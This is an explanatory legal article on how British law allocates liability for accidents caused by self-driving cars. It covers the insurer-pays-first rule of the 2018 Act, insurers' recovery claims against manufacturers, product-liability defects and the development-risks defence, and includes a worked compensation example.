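# Alex Glassbrook on manufacturer liability and insurer recovery for automated vehicle accidents

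## Glassbrook's work and the rule that the insurer pays first

Alex Glassbrook, a barrister at Temple Garden Chambers in London, writes about the law of automated vehicles in Britain, including who pays when a car that is driving itself injures someone. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), the car's motor insurer pays first. The insurer may then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident, which may include the company that built the car or wrote its software.

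Imperial College London, where Glassbrook is Honorary Senior Research Fellow in Road Transport Law, credits him with Britain's first book about driverless-car law, *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction* (2017). Three later texts bear on manufacturer liability. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (second edition, written in 2019), by Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, has a chapter on product liability. Glassbrook, Adam King and Lucy McCormick prepared the Bar Council's March 2021 *response to the Law Commission's third consultation paper on Automated Vehicles*. The response gives the views of the Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales. Glassbrook alone wrote the textbook *Advanced, Automated and Electric Vehicle Law* (Bloomsbury Professional, February 2024), which covers topics including motor insurance, vehicle defect claims and whether anyone can sue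 over downloaded software. When it was published, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), the British framework for authorising self-driving vehicles and regulating the companies behind them, was still a bill.

### The gap that the 2018 Act fills

A person hurt in an ordinary road accident sues the driver for negligence. The claimant must prove that the driver owed a duty of care, that the driving fell below the standard of a reasonable driver, and that this failure caused the injury or loss. The duty is rarely in dispute, and Glassbrook and colleagues observed that courts can settle most cases on their facts without debating legal principle. An insurer covers the driver's liability, because British law has required third-party motor insurance since 1930.

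If the car was driving itself, and perhaps empty, there may be nobody whose driving a court could find careless. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, by the legal scholar James Goudkamp, explains why Parliament did not leave the victim to sue the manufacturer. A victim might struggle to work out which company in a corporate group was responsible, and then to enforce a judgment against a company registered abroad. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act) makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but claims under it are expensive and, in Goudkamp's account, notorious for failing. The government also considered having all injured people claim on their own insurance, whatever kind of vehicle had hit them, but rejected this as too disruptive and costly.

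Parliament gave victims a claim directly against the insurer of the automated vehicle. The scheme works for victims whether or not the insurer recovers anything. But Goudkamp points out that unless the insurer recovers its money, people who pay motor premiums in the United Kingdom bear the cost of accidents for which a foreign company may be responsible.

### Which vehicles count, and when they are driving themselves

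Part 1 of the 2018 Act came into force on 21 April 2021. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to keep a list of vehicles that the minister considers capable of driving themselves safely in at least some circumstances, and that may lawfully be used that way on British roads in at least some circumstances. An "automated vehicle" is a vehicle on the list. Goudkamp points out that Part 1 doesn't cover a car that drives itself well until the minister lists it. He adds that Part 1 may still apply when a listed car that can cope with dual carriageways causes a crash in a crowded city street.

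In May 2026 the official page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), listed no vehicles. While the list is empty, Part 1 makes no insurer liable, so the arguments over its wording concern untested provisions. Pilot services may change that. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) records that operators could apply from 22 May 2026 to run self-driving taxi and bus services as pilots, and Mondaq's *Self driving vehicles take to the road* notes that a pilot vehicle must be on the section 1 list.

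The 2024 Act will abolish the list. Its second schedule deletes section 1 and substitutes the term "authorised automated vehicle", meaning a vehicle authorised under the new framework. In June 2026 the official text still marked Part 1 of the Act, to which that schedule belongs, as prospective. Until the schedule takes effect, a vehicle must still be listed for the rule that the insurer pays first to apply.

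The car must be on the list and must also have been "driving itself" at the time of the accident. Section 8 of the 2018 Act defines this as operating in a mode in which no individual controls the vehicle or needs to monitor it. A passenger who happens to be watching the road, without needing to, does not take the car outside the definition. Goudkamp doubts that a car parked in a dangerous place is "operating", even if it parked itself, and expects arguments over the moments when control passes between car and human.

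Level 3 (conditional automation) on the scale published by the standards body SAE International is a harder case. At this level the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. Glassbrook and colleagues thought such cars "highly unlikely" to come within the 2018 Act, because a car that needs constant monitoring, and may hand back the driving at any time, cannot be guaranteed to drive itself safely. The government had told the House of Lords in 2018 that the Act did not apply to Level 3. But by the end of 2020 the Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, thought some Level 3 systems would qualify. They proposed that a car could count as self-driving even if the person in the driving seat must respond to a clear and timely demand to take over, so long as that person need not watch for problems in the meantime. The Bar Council agreed.

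Glassbrook contributed to both texts, and they differ less than they seem to. The 2019 book assumed that a Level 3 user must monitor the car at all times. The SAE definition, as given in the Bar Council's glossary, requires only that the user be receptive to requests to intervene. Without its assumption, the book would have much less reason to exclude Level 3.

The 2024 Act will also replace this definition. The new test will be whether the vehicle is moving with an "authorised automation feature" engaged, and the authorisation will specify when a feature counts as engaged. The decision about whether the system needs a human monitor will then fall mainly to the authorising authority before the car is on the road, rather than to a judge after a crash.

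### What the insurer must pay for

The central rule, in section 2 of the 2018 Act, makes the insurer liable for damage that anyone suffers as a result of an accident caused by an insured automated vehicle while it is driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The victim does not have to show that anyone was at fault. Under section 8, the vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, so an insurer may have to pay a victim in full even if another motorist was also to blame.

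The person in the driving seat can claim too. This is a major change from ordinary accidents, where, as Goudkamp remarks, the driver is the only person who gets nothing from the driver's own compulsory insurance. Goudkamp also thinks that bystanders who suffer mental harm from seeing a stranger run down could recover from the insurer, though they could not recover from a human driver.

"Damage" means death, personal injury and damage to property, with some exceptions. The insurer does not have to pay under section 2 for:

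- the automated vehicle itself;
- goods that the vehicle or its trailer is carrying for hire or reward;
- property in the custody or under the control of the insured person.

For damage to other property, the insurer's liability for each accident is capped at the limit on compulsory motor insurance, which Goudkamp gives as £1.2 million. The insurer cannot use the policy to reduce its liability further, except in the two software cases that section 4 allows.

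Uninsured vehicles are a weak point. Section 2 makes the owner liable in place of an insurer only where the law does not require insurance, as with certain public bodies and the Crown, so it does not cover an owner who fails to buy a required policy. For conventional cars, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds, compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers under agreements with the government. The Bar Council noted in 2021 that the Bureau had not announced its position on automated vehicles, and supported a proposal to protect the victims of uninsured ones. The 2024 Act will also change the insurance condition to require that the car is "being used by an insured person", so the test will be whether a policy covers that person's use.

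### When the injured person was partly to blame

If the victim was also careless, the court in an ordinary claim compares the fault of the two sides and reduces the damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. An insurer under the 2018 Act has done nothing wrong, so section 6(3) treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault to allow the comparison. Section 3(1) then sets the reduction at the amount the 1945 Act would produce if the victim were suing "a person other than the insurer or vehicle owner".

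The 2018 Act does not say who this other person is. The Bar Council offered "a possible reading", on which section 3(1) treats the automated system as human when the court compares its fault with the injured person's. Suppose a pedestrian with injuries worth £100,000 stepped out without looking. The court would make the same deduction as if a human driver had driven as the car did. If that deduction is a quarter, the insurer pays £75,000. The Bar Council thought this reading might also support judging automated vehicles generally by the standard of a competent and careful human driver.

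Goudkamp arrives at much the same reading, a hypothetical motorist who drives as the car drove, but he calls the drafting "nothing short of an embarrassment". He would have preferred Parliament either to drop the reduction altogether or to base it solely on how far the claimant fell short of reasonable care. The hypothetical motorist is a difficult test to apply when the car drove as well as any careful human could have, because the insurer must still pay but the motorist has no fault to compare with the claimant's.

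The Bar Council agreed with the Law Commissions that the provisions were adequate for the time being, but accepted that the wording was complex enough that it "might be reviewed". The Law Commissions' final report in 2022 recommended no change because nobody yet had experience of the 2018 Act in real cases.

Under section 3(2), the person in charge of the vehicle recovers nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car begin to drive itself when it was not appropriate. A pedestrian hurt in the same accident keeps the whole claim. The Bar Council illustrated the difference between this rule and section 3(1) with an automated lane keeping system, which steers and controls speed on motorways. A driver who ignores the system's demand to take over might lose part of the damages under section 3(1), while a driver who should never have switched it on might lose all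 of them under section 3(2).

### Altered and out-of-date software

Section 4 of the 2018 Act allows the policy to exclude or limit the insurer's liability to an insured person for an accident that results directly from either of two things. The first is a software alteration that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about. The second is the person's failure to install an update that he or she knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. If the insured person is not the policyholder, such as a relative whom the policy covers, the exclusion for alterations applies only if that person knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited them.

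The insurer must still pay a stranger whom the car injures, but it may then recover the money from the insured person at fault, as far as the policy allows. This gives the insurer someone to pursue besides the manufacturer. It also exposes the owner to a new kind of risk, and the Bar Council counted updating safety-critical software among the responsibilities that private motorists have not usually had. Goudkamp expects difficulty in cases where the accident would have happened anyway and the missing update only made it worse.

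### Why disputes about negligence survive

Under the 2018 Act, most victims do not have to argue about who drove carelessly, but Glassbrook and colleagues gave three reasons why such arguments would continue.

Section 2(7) preserves every other person's liability for the accident, so a victim could ignore the insurer and bring an ordinary negligence claim against someone else. The book described this as possible in theory but unlikely in practice, because claiming against the insurer is much easier.

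Some accidents also fall outside the 2018 Act, and this seems the most important reason at present. Goudkamp imagines a car that needs a human monitor and hits a pedestrian because of a defect in its technology, too suddenly for the human to prevent it. The car was not "driving itself", so the insurer is not liable under section 2, and the human was not negligent. London's first robotaxis also need a human monitor. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars with a licensed driver, who must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible while the software drives. An injured passenger or cyclist would have to claim under the ordinary law.

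The remaining reason is that the insurer, having paid the victim, may try to recover from another driver or from the user-in-charge, the person in the vehicle who is able to take the controls. It then has to prove what the victim did not have to prove. Glassbrook and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Level 3 car travelling at 50 mph in the middle lane of a dual carriageway. The car starts to move left, and the user feels that it is cutting in too close to a red car but trusts the sensors, and the two cars collide. In a second version, the user takes over and steers back to the middle lane, where a blue car that had begun to accelerate runs into the back of the user's car. To decide whether the user was negligent to wait in the first version or to take over in the second, a court would want to know how quickly people react, how long that model takes to switch to manual control, whether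 it gave a warning and what data it recorded. In the book, Glassbrook and colleagues expected accident claims to become "significantly more technical and expensive as a result". They also pointed to a different kind of claim where the technology was wholly or partly the cause, in product liability, against the manufacturer or another supplier.

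## How an insurer recovers its payment under section 5

An insurer that has to compensate a victim, and blames the car's technology for the accident, can use section 5 of the 2018 Act to recover its payment. Anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident is under "the same liability" to the insurer. This may be the manufacturer, a software developer, a garage that botched a repair or another motorist, and the insurer can choose whom to pursue.

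Section 5 of the 1987 Act defines the kinds of damage for which a producer must pay. It is separate from the section 5 under which an insurer recovers its payment, although both can matter in one claim.

### When the insurer can sue, and for how much

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer's right to recover from the manufacturer arises only when the amount it owes the victim is settled by a court judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement. A ruling that the insurer is liable, with damages left for later, does not seem to be enough, because the section refers to the amount.

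Section 10A of the Limitation Act 1980 gives the insurer two years from settlement to start proceedings. Scottish law allows the same period. If a case settles four years after the crash, the manufacturer can therefore face a claim nearly six years after the crash. If an accident has several victims, each settlement starts its own two-year period. A court can allow more time if the manufacturer deliberately concealed a relevant fact, but it cannot set the limit aside simply because that would be fair, as it sometimes can for an injured person.

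In *The road ahead*, the law firm Hogan Lovells told manufacturers that an insurer must have "settled and paid" the victim's claim before suing them, but the Act requires only settlement. This matters when a court orders payments for the rest of a victim's life, because the insurer's two years to sue start at the judgment.

An insurer can recover from a person no more than that person owed the victim. Section 5(4) applies this cap to the insurer and the victim together, so a manufacturer does not pay twice for the same injury. If the insurer recovers more, excluding interest, than it agreed or was ordered to pay the victim, it must give the victim the difference, so it cannot profit from a low settlement. The section caps recovery at the manufacturer's own liability, although Hogan Lovells wrote that insurers could recover only what they had paid out and counted this as a big advantage for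 manufacturers.

Section 6(5) of the 2018 Act also prevents an insurer with a recovery right from seeking a contribution. Normally, when two people are liable for the same damage, the one who pays can ask a court to make the other contribute a fair share. On a literal reading, the insurer does not need this, because section 5 makes the other person liable to the insurer for everything they owed the victim, and English law generally lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Suppose a speeding motorist and a software fault together caused a crash. The insurer could apparently claim the whole sum from the motorist, whose carelessness would be much easier to prove than a software fault. The motorist's own insurer would then have to decide whether to seek a contribution from the manufacturer.

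### Why the insurer has more to prove than the victim

Section 5 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 only transfers an existing liability. The victim had to show only that an automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer must prove the case that the victim would have had to bring without the Act. The Act's official explanatory notes describe this as recovery "under existing common and product law". For accidents caused by the technology, that usually means a claim in negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

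Sometimes the insurer will have nobody to pursue. Suppose a car swerves to avoid a falling branch and hits a cyclist. The insurer must pay, but if the manufacturer took reasonable care and the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, nobody else owes the cyclist anything and the insurer bears the loss. Phillip Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, also expects cases in which a car drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, yet no designer or programmer was careless and the car is not legally defective.

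Morgan, a legal scholar at the University of York, sets out what a negligence claim against the companies behind a car would involve. The insurer must first identify the careless party, though different firms may have built the vehicle, written the driving software, supplied the training data and issued the updates. It must then show that this party fell below the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner in its field, that the failure caused the accident, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable at the time of the failure. A manufacturer might argue that a hacker, or something the system learned after delivery, broke the chain of causation. Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but only if the defendant had sole control of the thing that did the harm, which is often not the case for a car on the road.

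To claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the insurer must prove a defect that at least partly caused the damage. It does not have to prove carelessness or that the harm was foreseeable. A company that imported the car into the United Kingdom to sell it is liable alongside the manufacturer, which helps the insurer if the manufacturer is abroad. A dealer is liable only if it fails to identify the producer, the importer or its own supplier after a request from "the person who suffered the damage". An insurer that may want to sue the dealer should therefore ask the victim to make the request promptly.

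### Damage that the 1987 Act does not cover

The Bar Council called product liability law "a poor fit" with autonomous vehicles, partly because it excludes some kinds of damage. The 1987 Act covers death and personal injury but not damage to the defective product itself. If a faulty sensor makes a new car crash, the owner cannot claim the value of the car under the Act, even though the sensor was only a small part of it. The owner may be able to claim if the faulty sensor was a replacement fitted years later, because the exclusion covers a product "supplied with" the defective component in it.

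The Bar Council also objected that only consumers can claim for damage to property. The property must be of a kind ordinarily intended for private use, and the person who suffers the loss must intend to use it mainly in that way. This covers a family's garden wall but not a shop, a delivery van or a bus shelter. The Act also excludes property claims of £275 or less. The insurer's liability under the 2018 Act is not limited to private property, so the insurer must bear the cost of damage to shops and vans unless it can prove negligence or find another basis for a claim.

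### The ten-year cut-off

The Bar Council's other criticism is of the time limit. Section 11A of the Limitation Act 1980 ends any claim under the 1987 Act ten years after the producer supplied the product to someone else. The Bar Council cited industry figures showing that cars scrapped in 2015 were on average 13.9 years old. A car of that age would have been on the road for almost four years after claims against its manufacturer under the 1987 Act had ended. A component maker's ten years run from the date it supplied the component, so its liability may end before the car manufacturer's.

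The ten-year cut-off may defeat an insurer's claim even when the two years under section 10A have not run out. If a manufacturer supplies a car to a dealer on 1 March 2027, the ten years end on 1 March 2037. If the car injures someone in 2036 and the insurer settles in 2038, section 10A appears to give the insurer until 2040 to sue. But section 11A extinguishes the right itself, not only the ability to sue on it. By 2038 the manufacturer no longer owes the victim anything under the 1987 Act, so there is probably nothing left to transfer to the insurer. The insurer could not have sued earlier, because it had no right to sue until it settled.

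The answer is less clear if the insurer settles in December 2036 and sues in December 2037. The manufacturer was still liable when the recovery right arose, so the insurer can argue that it acquired a separate right with its own two-year limit. The manufacturer can reply that "the same liability" comes with the same cut-off. It can also argue that the claim is really one under the 1987 Act, so section 11A displaces the earlier time limits in the Limitation Act, including section 10A. Neither statute settles the point, although according to the explanatory notes Parliament added the special time limits to avoid uncertainty between the existing periods for product liability and personal injury. A cautious insurer would settle and sue before the car's tenth anniversary. After that it would have to prove negligence, which has no ten-year cut-off in injury cases.

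Reform may change some of this. The Bar Council had supported a review of product liability as a whole, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to restart the ten-year period when a producer substantially modifies a product, and to allow 25 years for latent harm. Restarting the period could help an insurer if the manufacturer had substantially altered an older car. The 25-year period would rarely matter in a collision, because the injury is usually obvious at once. The Commission would also extend compensation to property with mixed private and professional uses, which might include a plumber's van that is also the family car, but not a shop. Its list of key proposals doesn't include damage to the product itself. The final report is due in late 2027.

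### A worked example

A pedestrian steps into the road without looking. A car that is driving itself brakes too late, hits the pedestrian and swerves into a shop front. The pedestrian's injury claim is worth £400,000 before the court reduces it by 25% for the pedestrian's own fault. Repairing the shop front costs £30,000. The car, worth £35,000, is beyond repair. In this example, the car is less than ten years old and a defect in its original equipment caused the crash.

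| Loss | Insurer pays under the 2018 Act | Recoverable from the manufacturer under the 1987 Act | Recoverable only by proving negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's injuries | £300,000 | £300,000 | – |
| Shop front | £30,000 | £0 | £30,000 |
| The car | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Total | £330,000 | £300,000 | £30,000 |

The insurer pays £330,000. If it proves the defect, it can recover the £300,000 for the pedestrian. The shop front is business property, so to recover the other £30,000 from the manufacturer, the insurer would have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

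Section 2 of the 2018 Act does not require the insurer to pay the £35,000 for the car, so the insurer has no right to recover it. The 1987 Act also excludes this loss, and negligence law generally gives no compensation for damage that a defective product does to itself. The owner must rely on comprehensive insurance or a contract claim against the seller.

The table applies the same 25% reduction to both claims, but the reductions may differ. Under the 1987 Act, the court treats the defect as the manufacturer's fault and compares it with the pedestrian's fault, while the reduction in the insurer's liability may depend on comparing the pedestrian with an imaginary human driver. If the court deducted 40% in the claim against the manufacturer, the manufacturer would owe only £240,000 and the insurer would lose £60,000 on the pedestrian's claim.

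If the insurer instead agreed to pay the pedestrian £350,000, the manufacturer's liability would still be £300,000, and the insurer would have to bear the extra £50,000. If it settled for £260,000 and then recovered £300,000 from the manufacturer, it would have to give the pedestrian the extra £40,000. An insurer that expects to recover its money therefore has good reason to value the claim accurately and to keep evidence of how it did so, because the manufacturer took no part in the settlement and can dispute the figure.

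### Evidence and costs

Much of the evidence will be in the car's data, which the manufacturer may control. In December 2020 the Law Commissions proposed a legal duty to disclose data to insurers where it is necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately. The Bar Council agreed that access to relevant data was "essential to the efficient working of the insurance regime", provided privacy and security were safeguarded and insurers received only data relevant to the claim.

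The Bar Council was more hesitant about a proposal to store the data for three years, the usual time limit for an injury claim. It saw the reason for the proposal but wanted more research into the volume of data, the cost of storing it and the risks to cybersecurity and the environment. Some other countries required only six months. The Bar Council also noted that even three years would not guarantee an insurer the data in every claim, because a claimant can start proceedings just before the deadline and serve them later, and courts can sometimes extend the deadline. It suggested that the procedures parties follow before going to court should provide for the prompt download of accident data to the insurers of all the drivers involved.

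Downloading the data early matters even more for recovery claims. If a victim sues near the end of the third year after the accident and the case settles two years later, the insurer might not sue the manufacturer until the seventh year. The Law Commissions later recommended keeping the data for 39 months, which would still be too short in such a case.

Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* explains that the 2024 Act does not itself require data to be disclosed to insurers, but lets the government make data sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle or licensing an operator. When it called for evidence in December 2025, the government had accepted a duty to disclose in principle but had not decided whether insurers should receive basic status data or fuller operating records. That choice could determine whether many recovery claims are practical. A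 record of when the system was on, and whether it asked the human to take over, may be enough to decide if the insurer must pay the victim, but it is unlikely to show why the software failed, for example, to recognise a pedestrian.

The risk of paying the other side's costs also deters insurers from suing. In England and Wales the loser of a civil case usually pays the winner's legal costs, but a special rule generally protects people who bring injury claims and lose. Hogan Lovells pointed out that an insurer suing a manufacturer has no such protection. The insurer's own costs may also be high. Morgan notes that ordinary road accident cases seldom need expert witnesses, because courts treat careless driving as a matter of common sense, whereas a claim about defective software would probably need several. Few insurers would sue over the £30,000 shop front alone.

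### Insurers as indirect regulators

Despite these difficulties, Morgan argues that the 2018 Act turns insurers into indirect regulators of automated vehicles, although he finds no sign that Parliament discussed this purpose. Insurers can charge more to cover models that crash more often, which makes those models harder to sell. They can also sue, and are better placed to do so than an injured pedestrian, who has one accident and little money for experts. An insurer can see patterns across thousands of cars, combine claims and afford a test case that would not be worthwhile for a single accident. Morgan considers these recovery claims the real value of the Act's approach.

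He also considers what might stop insurers from suing. Some will have commercial ties with manufacturers that they don't want to damage, but he thinks many will not. Manufacturers may withhold data, especially if they have set up their own insurance companies. Morgan replies that other insurers could refuse to cover those cars or insist on fitting their own recording devices. But a manufacturer that can insure its own cars has less to fear from a refusal. On the other hand, if the manufacturer's subsidiary pays the victims, the manufacturer's group already bears the cost and no recovery claim is needed.

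Morgan considers the lack of any new ground for suing the most serious obstacle. Unless the 1987 Act is reformed, he expects the insurer to bear the loss in most accidents caused by the automated vehicle itself. If he is right, lawsuits will put little pressure on manufacturers, and that pressure may come late. Hogan Lovells warned that a manufacturer might not learn of a fault until an insurer sued, by which time more claims could have built up.

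Higher premiums are a more promising way to put pressure on manufacturers, because an insurer can charge more for a model with a bad accident record without proving that the model is defective. But the car's owner pays the premium, so a higher one affects the manufacturer only if buyers compare insurance costs or if the manufacturer runs the fleet.

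## Software as a product, defects and the development-risks defence

To win under the 1987 Act, an insurer must show that a defective product caused the damage, and then defeat any defence the manufacturer raises. Parliament wrote these rules long before cars could drive themselves. In *How will the new era of driverless vehicles impact the law* (2021), the barrister Harry Lambert described the Act as a law for "exploding fridges" and drugs with unforeseen side effects. Chapter 9 of the 2019 book by Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan and chapter 10 of Glassbrook's 2024 textbook cover claims under the Act.

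### When software counts as a product

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a component of another product. Lawyers generally accept that software is not electricity, so the Act covers it only if it counts as goods. Leah Grolman noted in *Autonomous Vehicles, Software and Product Liability* in 2019 that no court in the United Kingdom had decided whether it does.

The Bar Council thought it "highly likely" that software pre-loaded on a car's computer would count as a product. It called over-the-air updates, such as those Tesla sends to its cars, "a grey area".

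Pre-loaded software causes less difficulty because a car is plainly goods. An insurer can argue that the whole car was unsafe without showing that the code itself was a product. It does have to show this to sue the software developer, which it might want to do if the carmaker is insolvent. Grolman points out that a developer who delivers a driving system on a hard disk supplies a product, while one who sends the same system by download does not. The same fault could then have different legal results depending on how the software was delivered, which Grolman considers unprincipled.

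The courts drew this line in cases about other areas of law. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. Sir Iain Glidewell, in the Court of Appeal, said that a disk containing a program was goods but the program itself was not. His remark does not bind later judges, because the court did not need it to decide the case. The supplier's employee had loaded the program from a disk and taken the disk away, so Glidewell thought the council had received no goods. On that reasoning, a garage that installs an update from a memory stick and keeps the stick may not supply a product either.

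In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database wanted to keep it until the publisher paid its bill. The Court of Appeal ruled that it could not, because the right to keep a debtor's property until payment applies only to physical things.

*Software Incubator* concerned a sales agent that claimed compensation after a software company ended its agency. The relevant regulations protected only agents who dealt in "goods". In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that software sent electronically did not qualify. According to Lambert, Lady Justice Gloster acknowledged that the distinction "seems artificial" but left the problem to Parliament. The Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had not yet ruled when the Bar Council wrote its response. In September 2021 the European court ruled for the agent, holding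 that supplying software electronically for a fee, with a perpetual licence to use it, can be a "sale of goods".

This helps insurers but does not settle the meaning of the 1987 Act. The court was interpreting a directive that protects commercial agents, and a narrow reading would have left agents unprotected merely because their customers downloaded the software. The 1987 Act implements a different directive. In June 2021 the same court held under that directive that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical paper. A driving update differs from advice because it controls the car directly, but a manufacturer could still use the case to argue that the law covers only physical things.

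An over-the-air update may also come free, with no new licence. Under the 1987 Act, even a gift can be a "supply", but only if it is a gift of goods. Parliament has since created a separate category of "digital content" in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which suggests that it did not regard downloaded software as ordinary goods. The grey area that the Bar Council identified therefore remains.

### When a driving decision is a defect

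Under section 3 of the 1987 Act, a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's marketing, instructions, warnings and likely uses, and when the producer supplied it. The court cannot infer a defect merely because a later product is safer, for example because a manufacturer's 2032 model brakes sooner than the car it supplied in 2027.

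The insurer does not always have to explain exactly what went wrong. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a case about a mountain bike with a broken handlebar, the Court of Appeal allowed the judge to infer a defect by ruling out other explanations. This may help an insurer that can show the car steered into a wall in clear weather but cannot explain why the software steered it there.

It is harder to say how well the car ought to drive. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the traditional test suits products in a fixed condition, while products with AI components exhibit "behavior". The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but not for products. Lambert doubts that the public or judges know what people are entitled to expect of an automated car.

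In Temple Garden Chambers' *Robots on Wheels* (2018), the text of a talk to a Rotary club in Harpenden, Glassbrook thought perfect safety was unlikely to be the standard, but saw "some force" in expecting an autonomous vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver, and preferably safer. Glassbrook called how to prove that a vehicle met the standard "another question entirely".

A comparison with human drivers can give opposite answers, depending on how the court makes it. Suppose a self-driving model seriously injures 40 people over a distance in which human drivers would seriously injure 100. Ten of the 40 were standing near stationary fire engines at night. The software tends to misread these fire engines, while a careful driver would almost never hit one. The manufacturer can say that its car is far safer than the drivers it replaces. The insurer can say that any careful driver would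 have avoided these ten people. The average for human drivers also includes those who are drunk, tired or speeding, so it is a fairly low standard.

The manufacturer could find support in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish case about a metal hip joint that reached the Supreme Court. The parties agreed that people were entitled to expect the joint to be about as safe as the existing joints patients would otherwise have received. The patient lost because the statistics did not prove that the joint was less safe. If a court treated a human driver as the equivalent of the older joints, the insurer in this example would struggle to show a defect.

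But patients receive the benefits of a hip joint as well as its risks, whereas a pedestrian has not chosen the car or accepted its particular weaknesses. The 2024 Act's safety principles must also aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which a court might treat as some evidence of what the public may expect.

The insurer would have a much stronger case that the ten injuries resulted from a defect if engineers could have corrected the fire-engine fault without creating other dangers. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, the High Court said that a judge could consider whether a safer design was practicable and weigh its risks and benefits. A manufacturer might reply that a car that brakes for every doubtful shape would cause rear-end collisions. An isolated misjudgement in very unusual conditions would be harder to classify.

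Lambert asks whether a manufacturer can be liable for a mistake made by a product it marketed as learning from mistakes. The marketing is relevant, but it seems a weak defence to a claim by an injured stranger. The test under the Act is what people generally are entitled to expect, and few pedestrians would expect to be put at risk while a car learns. Nicholas Bevan, in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, also worries that manufacturers will put long warnings in manuals, knowing that many owners will ignore them, and that publicity about accidents will lower the public's expectations. If so, a poor safety record could make it harder to prove a defect. The word "entitled" gives some protection against this, because the court decides what people have a right to expect, not what they have become used to.

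The law remains unsettled. Lunt and Samuel (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, list how to assess defects in learning systems among the United Kingdom's open policy questions.

### The development-risks defence

Even if the car was defective, section 4(1)(e) of the 1987 Act may protect the manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer must prove that, when it supplied the product to someone else, scientific and technical knowledge was not such that a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". Estates Gazette wrote that the Act's other defences "seem fair enough" but noted that this one was controversial.

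The European Commission argued in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that this wording was too generous to producers, because it seemed to make the defence depend on what a reasonable producer would have found. Under the directive, the defence depends on whether the state of knowledge allowed anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice rejected the challenge, since no British court had read the Act in a way that conflicted with the directive. It held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, not only usual industry practice, but that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer supplied the product.

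A carmaker cannot establish the development-risks defence just by showing that its own engineers were unaware of the defect or that its competitors ran no better tests. Published research on how driving software fails would normally count against the carmaker, but a competitor's confidential test results might not, because the carmaker had no access to them.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) narrowed the defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The authorities knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first no test could identify which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence did not apply, because once a risk is known, a producer cannot rely on the defence even if it was impossible to find the defect in the particular item. The Court of Appeal also rejected the defence in *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), where an elastic strap on a pushchair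 accessory had injured a child's eye. The absence of earlier accident reports did not show a gap in scientific and technical knowledge.

These decisions would make the defence difficult to use for many driving errors. Suppose a car fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Nobody has recorded that exact failure, but researchers know that image-recognition systems can misread reflections and unfamiliar shapes. The insurer would compare the case with the infected blood, arguing that the manufacturer knew of the type of error but not when it would happen. The manufacturer would reply that hepatitis was a specific danger, whereas "software sometimes misreads things" is so general that treating it as a known risk would abolish the defence for anything containing AI.

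Whether the defence succeeds depends on how broadly the court describes "the defect". The insurer should have the better argument if researchers had described this kind of failure and existing simulation methods could have revealed it. The manufacturer has a better chance if the failure came from an entirely new kind of interaction that no existing test could have exposed. Bevan expected a manufacturer such as Tesla to use the defence with "relative ease" because its technology was so new. The blood case suggests that the defence would be harder to use than Bevan expected, at least for known types of error.

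When a car keeps learning after sale, it is harder to say when a defect arose. If the car gradually learns to pull out into smaller gaps in traffic, the manufacturer can first rely on section 4(1)(d), which protects a producer if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The insurer can answer that the car was defective from the start because its system could learn to drive dangerously and nothing prevented this. To use the development-risks defence, the manufacturer would then need to prove that nobody could have discovered this weakness. That would be hard, since learning systems are well known to risk picking up unwanted behaviour.

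Updates give the manufacturer a much better argument. Suppose it supplies a safe car in 2027 and sends an over-the-air update in 2030 that makes the car misjudge the speed of motorcycles. If the update is itself a product, the court will consider what people were entitled to expect, and what science could reveal, in 2030. If it is not a product, the insurer can claim only for a defect in the car, which was safe in 2027. The manufacturer can therefore rely on section 4(1)(d) and does not need the development-risks defence, even if a simple test in 2030 would have exposed the fault. The insurer would have to prove negligence. But if the fault was already in the car in 2027 and a later update failed to cure it, the original defect still supports a claim.

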